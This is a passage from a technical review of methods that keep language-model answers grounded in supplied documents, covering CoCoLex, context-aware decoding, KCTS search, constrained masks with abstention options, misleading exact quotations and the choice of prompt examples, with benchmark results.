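| AQuAECHR | 89.7 → 92.3 | 80.7 → 91.2 | 52.8 → 60.1 | 48.3 → 66.3 |
| CLERC | 74.0 → 79.5 | 55.9 → 62.8 | 42.4 → 58.1 | 23.4 → 35.0 |

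Faithfulness improved in every case, but by only 3.8 points on average for Mistral and by one point on OALQA. About three quarters of the gain came from copying with a fixed weight λ of 0.5. The confidence rule added an average of 1.0 point for Mistral and 2.0 for Saul, and some of that may reflect a different typical weight. A fixed weight of 0.8 would have been a useful comparison.

Copying didn't noticeably harm the writing. Automatic scores for fluency and coherence never fell by more than a point, and Mistral's coherence on CLERC rose from 78.4 to 90.6. CoCoLex was also less affected by irrelevant material. When the researchers increased the number of passages on CLERC from three to ten, Mistral's faithfulness fell by 7.9 points with ordinary decoding and by 1.7 with CoCoLex. Generating each token took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long with CoCoLex.

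All the tests used a repetition penalty of 1.5, which may have inflated CoCoLex's gains. The penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In some common software it also covers the prompt, which would make the model less likely to use the evidence's own words. This would hurt ordinary decoding, while CoCoLex's copying distribution could restore those words. Santosh and colleagues don't say which text the penalty covered.

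A legal expert also rated answers to 25 of the human rights questions, giving CoCoLex 4.44 out of 5 for faithfulness and ordinary decoding 4.24. The difference is five points in total, which is weak evidence by itself. One question, about restrictions on the right to marry, does show why legal wording matters. CoCoLex kept the court's point that such restrictions do not have to meet a "pressing social need", while ordinary decoding left it out. STOC-TOT's word list, which lacks "not", would have made the point hard to express.

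### Amplifying the effect of the document

Context-aware decoding, an earlier method, never checks which words the evidence contains. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at each step, once with the document and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the scores:

$$s'(v) = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{with}}(v) - \alpha\,s_{\text{without}}(v).$$

In terms of probabilities, this means

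$$p'(v) \propto p_{\text{with}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}(v)}{p_{\text{without}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose that without the logbook the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to 2001, 0.05 each to 1998 and 2004, and 0.10 to all other tokens combined. With the logbook, the probabilities are those in the earlier table. Setting α to 1 raises the probability of 1998 from 0.30 to 0.70 and lowers that of 2001 from 0.50 to 0.12. Context-aware decoding can also favour a paraphrase. If the question is how many years passed before the inspection, the logbook makes "six" more likely, and the method raises its probability further.

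The gains in 2023 were large for models not trained to follow instructions. On documents in which researchers had replaced the answer with a different name, LLaMA 30B's exact match score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The instruction-trained Flan-T5 11B gained much less, from 73.0% to 77.1%, and on unaltered documents its score fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

Context-aware decoding can replace a correct answer that the model would otherwise have given. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example in which the question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage names Michael Gambon. Llama answered correctly, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. Invented probabilities show how this can happen. Suppose Gambon has a probability of 0.90 with the passage and 0.95 without it, while Harris has 0.05 with it and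 0.002 without. With α at 1, Gambon's weight becomes 0.90²/0.95 = 0.85 and Harris's becomes 0.05²/0.002 = 1.25. Harris wins because the passage made his name 25 times as likely, even though it was still very unlikely.

Tao and Agrawal therefore use the model's predictions with or without the passage, whichever are more decisive, and contrast the two only when neither is clear. The contrast was needed for 1% to 2% of tokens. Their method can return a correct answer from memory that is not grounded in the passage.

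CUAD, which has the shortest answers, was the only legal collection on which context-aware decoding raised faithfulness for both models. With Mistral on CLERC, faithfulness fell from 74.0 to 66.4. Context-aware decoding was also slower than CoCoLex, taking about 1.7 times as long per token as ordinary decoding.

### A soft constraint, a span constraint and a prompt on the same questions

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested all three remedies on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The answers were only a few words long. The table gives average F1 in percent, first for passages with a replaced answer and then for ordinary passages.

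| Method | Replaced answer | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 56.9 | 74.7 |
| Instruction to use only the passage | 60.3 | 74.6 |
| Instruction to copy the answer from the passage | 59.6 | 73.4 |
| Context-aware decoding | 62.4 | 72.6 |
| Span constraint | 61.4 | 76.3 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 65.2 | 77.0 |

Context-aware decoding helped more than either instruction when the passage contradicted the model's memory, but did worse than both on ordinary passages. Across all the ordinary questions, it turned 12.2% of correct answers into wrong ones, whereas sampling a second time did so for 2.7%. The span constraint improved both scores. The questions suit it because most answers are names or dates printed in the passage. The program also lifted the constraint if none of the 64 most likely tokens fitted.

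Accept-or-Repair did best by using the soft constraint only when the model's first answer failed a check. It keeps the first answer if the answer's words occur in the passage. Otherwise it tries context-aware decoding, then a similar method that contrasts the normal prompt with an instruction to ignore the passage. For one-sentence answers, it accepts the first answer if all the content words that aren't in the question occur in the passage. This resembles STOC-TOT's word list, but a paraphrase that fails the test only triggers another attempt. With replaced answers, the share of correct sentences rose from 64.9% to 73.3%.

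Decoding methods may lose their advantage over a prompt as models grow. With Llama 3.1 70B, the instruction to use only the passage raised the overall average, which includes a multiple-choice set, from 68.9 to 73.4, while context-aware decoding left it at 68.9. With Qwen3-32B, the results were about equal, at 74.2 for the instruction and 74.4 for context-aware decoding.

### Scoring whether an answer will be grounded

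CoCoLex and context-aware decoding adjust probabilities without judging whether the resulting claim is supported. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, train a classifier to do this. Given the evidence $k$ and an unfinished answer, it estimates the chance $f$ that the finished answer will be grounded. The simplest way to use it is to choose the token with the highest value of

$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,f(y_{\le t}, k).$$

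If the classifier scored 2001 at 0.1, 1998 at 0.9 and 2004 at 0.2, the products would be 0.05, 0.27 and 0.03.

KCTS also looks ahead by exploring a tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly follows the branch $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar f_i + c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_i},$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the branch's average groundedness score so far, $P_i$ is the model's probability for its token, $n_i$ counts visits to the branch, and $N$ counts visits to its parent. The constant $c$ controls how much the program explores branches it has seldom visited. After a set number of rounds, it writes the token it has visited most.

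To train the classifier, the researchers cut genuine answers short and had a model continue them from the wrong evidence. They labelled only the tokens after the cut as ungrounded, so the classifier learned where an answer stops being grounded.

With Flan-T5 XL, a small model of the time, KCTS raised the average human rating for groundedness across 100 conversational replies from 1.95 to 2.37 out of 3. Two of the three raters had co-written the paper. Using the search for only the first five tokens raised an automatic groundedness score from 75.7 to 85.9, and using it for 32 raised the score to 91.8, so the first five tokens account for well over half the gain. The search takes a lot of computation because every round runs both the language model and the classifier again, and the rounds start over for each new token.

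### What a soft constraint can't promise

Long quotations require far more accuracy than these methods offer. If each token has an independent 1% chance of error, only 37% of 100-token clauses are exact. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises this to 90%. Only a working mask can guarantee that every clause is exact. Santosh and colleagues didn't measure how often CoCoLex quoted exactly.

These methods don't guarantee that the documents support a claim either. CoCoLex can combine words from different passages into an unsupported claim, just as a word-list constraint can, and KCTS depends on a classifier that may be wrong. CoCoLex leaves room for synthesis, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't address tasks such as reconciling conflicting precedents.

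Soft constraints are still the better choice for explanatory text because they allow paraphrases. A system could add a mask like the one in Constrained Hybrid Decoding for quotations within that text.

These methods are also harder to use with commercial models than a mask is. CoCoLex needs the model's internal states, and context-aware decoding needs its token scores at every step, so Tao and Agrawal couldn't run any of the contrastive methods on GPT-5.2. Users can still give such a model a strict instruction, check whether the answer occurs in the passage, and ask again if it doesn't. Lee and colleagues tried using the strict instruction for the second attempts in Accept-or-Repair. The overall average was 71.9, compared with 74.9 for the full method and 68.6 for the instruction alone.

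## When the evidence is missing or a true quotation misleads

Masks and soft constraints both steer an answer towards the documents, which helps only if the documents contain the answer. Search results often lack it, and even when it is there, a system can quote the documents exactly and still mislead the reader.

### How often models answer without enough evidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines missing evidence without reference to the right answer. Documents give sufficient context for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in them. The pump logbook is sufficient for a question about when engineers replaced the pump, even if its date is wrong, but not for one about what the pump cost. Inconclusive or contradictory documents also count as insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is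 also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali's train journey from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

The researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition by listing the smaller questions that lead to an answer, working through them, and then writing 1 for sufficient context or 0 for insufficient. It was right on 93.0% of 115 hand-labelled cases, and on 87.0% when they removed the one solved example from the prompt. It rated the context insufficient for more than half of the questions sampled from MuSiQue.

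The table shows how four models responded to the 115 cases, in percent.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
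| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Joren and colleagues argue against abstaining whenever the context is insufficient because, on larger question sets, the best models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of those answers came from memory and some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, so a user who needs grounded answers would lose little if the model abstained.

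The researchers instead combine two signals to predict whether an answer is wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 s+\beta_2 p)}}.$$

Here $s$ is 1 if a smaller rating model finds the context sufficient and 0 if not, $p$ is the answering model's own estimate that it is right, and the program learns the weights $\beta$ from examples. The system abstains when the result exceeds a threshold. GopherCite similarly applies a threshold to its reward score. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right was 2% to 10% higher than with $p$ alone. The gain depended on the model and the questions, and Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue.

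Training a model to abstain was less successful. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some answers that lacked sufficient context. On MuSiQue, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but later tests found the same weakness. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took answerable questions, introduced faults such as a missing fact or a contradiction, and tested more than 30 models. With one document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, the best was DeepSeek-R1 at 47.4%. A refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure, so the models refused more often than these figures suggest. Some also refused too often. With one document, GPT-4o missed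 only 4.3% of the necessary refusals but refused more than 60% of the answerable questions.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that most models abstained when a document broke off before the answer, but often invented an answer when general knowledge could fill the gap. In a small test in November 2026, Mohammadi (2026, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*) asked three-part questions with material that often covered only one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, but on none when the prompt instructed it to use only the material.

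### Why a mask needs an exit

A mask can prevent a model from abstaining. Suppose a user asks when engineers painted the pump, but the logbook doesn't record the date. The model gives "Not stated" a probability of 0.96, and the table shows how two masks affect that probability.

| Answer | Before the mask | Mask allows only dates in the logbook | Mask also allows "Not stated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 0.96 | 0 | 0.97 |
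| 2004 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 1998 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Everything else | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

If the mask doesn't permit a refusal, the model has to give a date even when it would almost certainly have refused. The rescaled probabilities are 0.67 for one date and 0.33 for the other, the same as when the question was about the pump's replacement, which the logbook does record. Before rescaling, however, the permitted answers had a total probability of 0.45 for that question and have only 0.03 for this one. A program could record this total and flag low values, but the total would also be low if the model gave most of its probability to a paraphrase.

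*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how the form of an answer affects how often models invent content when there is no evidence. In one test, models had to describe how people had reacted to a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for sentiment, it invented one in all 40. When every field also accepted "insufficient_evidence" or an empty value, it invented none.

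That form was specified only in the prompt, so Claude Haiku 4.5 could refuse to fill it in and explain why, which it did in all 40 trials. A mask would have prevented this. *ExtractBench* (2026) makes a similar point about extracting data from long documents. A model can skip a field it can't complete when the form is only in the prompt, but not when the whole form is enforced.

Usman then applied a real mask to five open models, and adding the exit didn't reduce invented reactions. They appeared in 98% to 100% of trials without the exit and in 100% with it. In 203 trials, the models used "insufficient_evidence" 12 times to rate how controversial the post was, but never for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. Usman concludes that the models could use the exit but didn't when that meant giving up an answer. A simpler explanation is that they had little tendency to abstain, which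 a mask can preserve but can't create. The same five models invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers.

Every field that might lack evidence needs an option for saying so. In another test, on untranscribed customer calls, GPT-5.5 filled in a required sentiment field in all 20 trials but never invented a customer's words, writing "no quote available" in the quotation field instead. A span constraint on that field would block this accurate reply, because those words don't occur in the evidence.

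Allowing a model to abstain may still not be enough. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, asked three small Qwen3 models to choose one of ten software tools or answer "None", and the mask allowed all 11 answers. When no tool fitted the request, the models correctly abstained less often than with unrestricted answers in five of six comparisons. Four of these drops were statistically significant. The largest was 29.5 points, of which 6.0 came from limiting the answer to one line and 23.5 from the mask. Together, the mask and the line limit did help the models choose the right tool when there was one.

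Making abstention a separate decision may work better. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, used a mask that required a field containing either "answer" or "abstain", alongside a field for the answer. When the search results lacked the answer and the prompt explained when to abstain, three small models answered at most 1% of the questions. Two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were also among the five that had hardly used Usman's exit. The tasks were different, and models may be more likely to guess a crowd's mood from 12,400 likes than to guess a name. But the result is a reason to let the model decide whether to answer before a mask makes it start a quotation.

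If a model would normally write "The logbook doesn't give a date", a mask that accepts only "insufficient_evidence" as a refusal may make refusal very unlikely. Constrained Hybrid Decoding avoids this problem by leaving refusals in free text, but its models still answered many unanswerable questions.

### Exact words, wrong impression

The models Setiawan tested abstained much less often when a passage seemed to contain the answer. For one question about who sang a song, Setiawan changed only the singer's name in the passage, from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. Given the same instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of the questions with passages altered this way, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. By Joren and colleagues' definition, the altered passage is sufficient context, and an answer that repeats its claim is grounded, though false.

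A true passage can mislead as well. If the evidence is "The drug is not approved for children", a span constraint permits "approved for children". A system like Constrained Hybrid Decoding could therefore write "The drug is [approved for children]". The quotation is verbatim, but the sentence means the opposite of the evidence. Suppose someone asks whether children may take a company's tablets. These invented cases show four ways for an exact quotation to give a wrong answer:

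| Problem | Evidence | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped sentence | The tablets are not approved for children. | approved for children |
| Unresolved pronoun | The tablets are for adults. The company also sells a syrup. It is approved for children. | It is approved for children. |
| Wrong document | A leaflet for another company's tablets: The tablets are approved for children. | The tablets are approved for children. |
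| Omitted qualification | The tablets are approved for children. This applies only from the age of twelve. | The tablets are approved for children. |

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often copied text misleads in news summaries. They had 16 systems summarize the same 100 articles by copying sentences or parts of sentences. Four trained raters, including two of the researchers, checked the 1,600 summaries, with two raters for each, and found at least one fault in 30.3% of them.

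| Fault | Share of summaries | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar phrase has no clear referent | 15.4% | A summary begins with "That's why" but gives no reason. |
| A connecting word or clause lacks its context | 10.7% | A summary begins with "But". |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% | Readers may think that football players and wrestlers won a steak-eating contest. |
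| A pronoun or similar phrase refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | An army team seems to be collecting rubbish on Everest because most climbers fail to reach the top. |
| Copied pieces join into a false statement | 1.1% | Two hundred climbers seem to have died while cleaning up rubbish. |

Most of the faults made the summary unclear rather than false. Wrong referents and false connections, which introduce claims the article doesn't support, affected at most about 5% of summaries. The overall rate might also differ for short answers, since a single continuous quotation can't join distant sentences. But a model that puts a quotation into its own sentence also gives it a new context, as in the drug example.

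### Quoting whole sentences

Requiring the model to quote whole sentences, as ReClaim does, would prevent the cropped quotation about the tablets, because it would have to include "not". It wouldn't help in the other three cases, where the misleading quotation is already a whole sentence. Most of the systems in the news study copied whole sentences, and their summaries still had many faults. The requirement also makes answers longer and prevents short quotations, such as a date.

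A program could replace unclear pronouns with names. Zhang, Wan and Bansal tried this on references that pointed to the wrong thing. Their program flagged 32 cases, 28 of them real faults, but missed more than half of the roughly 60 faults that the raters had found. It correctly repaired 16 of the 28. A repaired sentence is no longer verbatim, so the program would have to mark the change.

### Showing the surrounding text

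Showing the sentences before and after a quotation would let a reader see a "not" that was cropped out, the syrup that "it" refers to, and an age limit in the next sentence. In the news study, the simplest system, which copied the first three sentences of each article, had the fewest faults, probably because consecutive sentences keep most of their context. Also showing the document's title would help a reader notice that the leaflet belongs to another company.

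But readers would still not see an age limit that appears ten pages later. Extra context also helps only people who read it, and much of the appeal of a short quotation is that it is quick to check. In their work on clinical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that readers often treat the mere presence of a citation as proof.

### Checking whether the passage supports the claim

A system can also use a second model to check each claim after writing it. The errors that model can detect depend on what it is given. In the clinical study, the checking model received only the question, the claim and its quotations. Its verdicts matched those of two human raters about as well as the raters matched each other. It was useful for finding details that a quotation didn't cover. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that low-dose aspirin should start from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its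 quotation recommended aspirin without giving a starting week.

A checker with so little context would probably accept "approved for children" as support for the claim that the tablets are approved for children, because it never receives the "not". GopherCite's reward model has the same limitation. The checker needs the surrounding text and the document's title. It also needs the whole document, and possibly later amendments, to find an age limit stated far from the quotation.

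*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system that checks separately whether a quotation is exact and whether it supports the claim. First, a program discards any quotation that isn't a continuous part of the cited passage, or that has fewer than two words or fewer than eight characters. A second model then has to confirm that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. The program would accept "approved for children", so the second model has to notice that the quotation is misleading. The minimum length would also exclude a correct one-word quotation such as "1998".

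A model shouldn't take over the exactness check, because it can report text that isn't there. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on legal citations with altered page numbers, asking whether the new pages supported the claims. In about two thirds of the wrong citations it accepted, GPT-5 wrote that the page expressly contained words that were not on it. When a citation includes a quotation, an ordinary text search can find this error.

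Small changes in how strongly a claim is stated are the hardest for a checker to judge. In Mohammadi's example, a document states that many job sites prohibit bots, and the answer turns this into a flat "no". Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote answers under an instruction to use only the material, then checked them itself. It found added or strengthened claims in 2% of the parts that the material covered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% of the same parts. Mohammadi's labels often differed from both models' verdicts, so the true rate is uncertain.

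A support check also doesn't establish whether the source is true, as GopherCite's answer about Red Bull showed. Setiawan tried to detect false passages by also having the model answer from memory. If the model was confident and another program found a passage that contradicted its answer, the system abstained. This cut answers based on planted errors from 41.6% to 14.0%, but also cut the share of questions answered with good evidence from 79.3% to 54.7%. The check works against the purpose of supplying documents, because it rejects a passage that correctly updates the model's memory. It also fails when the passage and the model's memory contain the same mistake.

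## Choosing better examples for the prompt

A developer who can't change how a model decodes can still rewrite the prompt's instructions and choose its solved examples. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried both on models that answered from memory when the passage gave a different answer.

### Asking for Bob's opinion

A plain prompt gives the passage and then the question. An opinion-based prompt presents the passage as something a person said and asks what that person thinks. For the pump question, the prompt would read: Bob said, "Engineers replaced the pump in 1998 and inspected it in 2004." When did engineers replace the pump in Bob's opinion?

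The idea is that a model can answer a factual question from memory, but needs Bob's statement to answer a question about what Bob thinks. The wording also resembles the "According to" test of Rashkin and colleagues.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with two simpler changes. One adds "based on the given text" to the question. The other puts first an instruction that a program generated and selected, such as "read the given information and answer the corresponding question".

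### Examples in which the passage is wrong

In a counterfactual example, the passage contradicts common knowledge and the answer follows the passage. If the passage puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" is Rome. In an ordinary factual example, the answer is Paris, which agrees with both the passage and the model's memory, so the example doesn't show the model which to follow.

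The researchers made such cases by replacing the answer in a real passage with a random name of the same type. In a passage about the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show, "Bosco" replaces "Lady Gaga". The rest stays the same, so Bosco performs songs from Lady Gaga's album *Joanne*.

They used altered passages as test questions too, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly without any passage. That left 2,773 for GPT-3.5. Every passage therefore contradicted something the model knew. If $o$ is the share of outputs containing the original answer and $s$ the share containing the substitute, the memorization ratio is

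$$M = \frac{o}{o+s}.$$

A model that always follows the passage has a ratio of zero. The table shows this ratio and exact match, both in percent, for altered passages from Natural Questions.

| Wording | Examples | GPT-3.5, memorization | GPT-3.5, exact match | Llama 2 7B, memorization | Llama 2 7B, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 35.2 | 6.2 | 44.6 | 3.5 |
| "Based on the given text" | None | 16.6 | 29.6 | 26.4 | 4.7 |
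| Instruction | None | 17.7 | 27.1 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| Opinion | None | 11.0 | 24.9 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Opinion and instruction | None | 9.1 | 48.6 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain | Factual | 53.3 | 35.1 | 41.1 | 19.4 |
| Opinion and instruction | Factual | 29.3 | 53.8 | 27.5 | 27.6 |
| Plain | Counterfactual | 7.0 | 80.2 | 8.4 | 39.2 |
| Opinion and instruction | Counterfactual | 3.0 | 85.2 | 5.2 | 49.6 |

With the plain wording, factual examples made GPT-3.5 answer from memory more often than no examples did, raising the ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%. With the best wording, they made both models answer from memory more often. They also raised GPT-3.5's exact match from 6.2% to 35.1%, presumably because they showed the model how short an answer should be. A developer who looked only at exact match would have thought the factual examples were a clear improvement.

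Factual examples did not cause this harm on a second task, relation extraction, in which the model identifies how two people or things in a sentence are related. They lowered GPT-3.5's ratio slightly, from 22.5% to 20.6%, while counterfactual examples lowered it to 14.8%. Llama 2's ratio fell from 81.6% without examples to 69.4% with factual ones and 16.2% with counterfactual ones.

Counterfactual examples had an advantage in this test because the same procedure produced both the examples and the test questions. They might help less when a document contradicts the model in subtler ways, but they did not seem to confuse the model on ordinary passages. On questions whose answers GPT-3.5 already knew, 93.6% of its outputs contained the right answer with the plain wording and counterfactual examples, compared with 92.1% with the plain wording and no examples.

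### The abstention test

To test questions that the evidence doesn't answer, the researchers used only 113 recent news questions, 50 of them unanswerable. Each came with search results and several answer choices, including an added "I don't know." The researchers picked three examples for the prompt at random and used the same three for every question.

GPT-3.5 correctly abstained on 30.6% of the unanswerable questions with the plain wording, 87.8% with the opinion wording and the instruction, and 89.8% with the three examples added as well. The examples therefore added about one correct abstention. GPT-3.5 answered every answerable question correctly with all three prompts.

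With Llama 2, changing the prompt reduced errors on unanswerable questions but increased them on answerable ones. With the plain wording and no examples, the model was right on 88.7% of the answerable questions and 14.3% of the unanswerable ones. With the best wording and the examples, it was right on 43.5% and 91.8%. Overall accuracy rose only from 55.9% to 64.9%, and most of the change came from the model answering "I don't know" more often, whether or not the question was answerable.

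### Instructions in later models

The opinion wording did worse in a later test on GPT-4o. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) wrote questions about Singapore government policies and removed from the supplied material the fact that answered each one. When a search program supplied the five closest remaining entries, the model abstained 38.4% of the time with the opinion wording, 40.2% with a basic request to cite sources, and 60.7% with a strict instruction to use only the material and abstain if it lacked the answer. The strict prompt explicitly mentioned abstaining, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the opinion wording, but an explicit rule is at least as easy to write.

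Small differences in an instruction still have large effects. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models passages that supported a false answer to questions about news events. When the prompt let the models use their own knowledge to settle conflicts, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 42.7% of the time and o4-mini 33.9%. A second prompt told them to check whether the passage was reliable, and either answer from it or abstain. The rates rose to 74.8% and 87.0%. The second prompt gave the passage priority, even though it also asked for a reliability check.

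These answers are false but follow the passage, so Lai and Huang count them as failures, while Zhou and colleagues would count them as successes. But the checking prompt also hurt grounding when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained.

### Picking the nearest example

Zhou and colleagues chose their counterfactual examples with KATE, a method from 2022 that finds the stored examples most similar to the new question. It works like this:

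1. A program converts each stored example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. It does the same for the new question.
3. It calculates how close the new question is to each example.
4. It puts the closest examples into the prompt, with their answers.

Closeness usually means cosine similarity, for which *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the formula

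$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

It equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose the new question is "When did engineers replace the pump?" and its embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but each one in this example has three.

| Stored example | Passage | Answer | Embedding | Similarity |
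|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did engineers replace the boiler? | Engineers replaced the boiler in 2001. | 2001 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| When did the bridge open? | Work on the bridge began in 1931, and it opened in 1934. | 1934 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Who inspected the lift? | Ada Cole inspected the lift. | Ada Cole | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

Since all the embeddings have length 1, the cosine similarity for the boiler example is the dot product, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the prompt has room for only one example, KATE selects this one.

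The boiler example may be a poor choice because its passage contains only one date, so it doesn't show the model how to choose between a replacement and an inspection. Its answer, 2001, is also the date the model already tended to invent for the pump. The bridge example is less similar but requires the right kind of choice.

*Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024) found signs of this problem on questions about long documents. With two examples in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored an F1 of 27.3 on the Qasper question set with the most similar examples, 28.2 with random ones and 28.4 with the least similar. On another set, QuALITY, the exact-match scores were 33.9%, 35.6% and 35.9%, in the same order. The differences are small, but on both sets the most similar examples gave the lowest score and the least similar gave the highest. The paper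 suggests that the model tended to copy the answer from a very similar example.

Zhou and colleagues chose both their factual and counterfactual examples by similarity, and didn't test random ones. Their large gains therefore come from the kind of example, and don't show that choosing the most similar ones helped.

Some papers call this kind of selection "retrieval-augmented generation", a term that more often means fetching documents to answer from. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) distinguishes the two. Unlike a better document, a better example gives the model no new evidence and only shows it what to do with the evidence it has.

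### Measuring whether an example helps

Another approach is to try each example and see whether it makes the right answer more likely. Hashimoto, Raman and Bendersky (2023), in *Take One Step at a Time to Know Incremental Utility of Demonstration*, compare the probability $u$ of the right answer with the example and the probability $u_0$ without it:

$$r = \frac{u - u_0}{\max(u, u_0)^{\ell}}.$$

When $\ell$ is 0, this is the plain difference. When $\ell$ is 1, the difference is divided by the larger probability, so going from 0 to 0.1 counts for much more than going from 0.9 to 1. Values in between gave the best results, especially 0.8.

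In the pump example, the model gives 1998 a probability of 0.30 without any example. With invented values for the effect of each example, and $\ell$ at 0.8, the ranking changes:

| Example | Similarity | Probability of 1998 | Usefulness $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | 0.96 | 0.20 | −0.26 |
| Bridge | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Lift | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

This calculation requires the right answer, which isn't available for a real user's question. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore measured usefulness on questions with known answers and trained a small model to predict it. For a new question, a search program finds the 50 most similar examples, and the small model picks those with the highest predicted usefulness.

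On Google's Flan-PaLM 2, the trained selector nearly always did better than choosing examples by similarity alone. The largest gain came in a test of sorting sexist comments into four categories, where the score was 41.5 without examples, 48.5 with the five most similar ones and 57.7 with the five the selector chose. In a test for detecting English sarcasm, adding the single most similar example lowered the score from 58.5 to 55.4. The researchers also found that some of the ten most similar examples made the right answer less likely.

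None of their tasks involved answering from documents. The closest was marking expressions of opinion in a text. With five examples, the English score was 53.8 when they were chosen by similarity and 58.7 when they were chosen by a selector trained on the plain probability $u$. The method also rates each example separately, so it could choose five useful examples that all show the same thing.

Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a system that selects examples for the prompt. The selected examples improved GPT-2's results by an average of 5.8% on new tasks, but the benefit was small on the smallest GPT-3 model and shrank further on larger ones, an early sign that larger models benefit less from example selection.

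### How many examples, and in what order

Selection matters most when the prompt has room for only a few examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports that similar examples did far better than random ones in short prompts, but the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. When the model had to generate text rather than a label, similar examples sometimes did worse than random ones. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found no significant gain from elaborate selection over random choice across 18 datasets. Filling the remaining space in the prompt with artificially generated examples improved results by 5%.

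*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025), citing earlier work, still calls selection the most critical factor. The two positions are compatible if they concern different numbers of examples. For answers from documents, the case with fewer examples is usually the relevant one, because each example must include its own passage.

A common compromise is to choose examples that are similar to the question but different from one another. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that this worked for relation extraction on two sets of questions, with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. *TraceLLM* (2026), which matches software requirements to one another, did significantly better on Gemini 1.5 Flash with varied examples than with randomly chosen ones.

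The order of the examples is harder to assess. Five examples can be arranged in 120 ways, and few developers test more than one. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* puts the most similar example first, and Hashimoto and colleagues also order theirs by score, but neither shows that this is the best order for grounded answers. The order of the documents seems to matter. In tests by Yeginbergen and colleagues, each biomedical question came with five documents, and 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two.

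### Radiology reports and current models

The most direct recent test is Sinha and McDonald's *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026). They gave 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 614 questions about 104 reports. For each question, the models had to quote the shortest passage that answered it or declare it unanswerable. A quarter of the questions were unanswerable.

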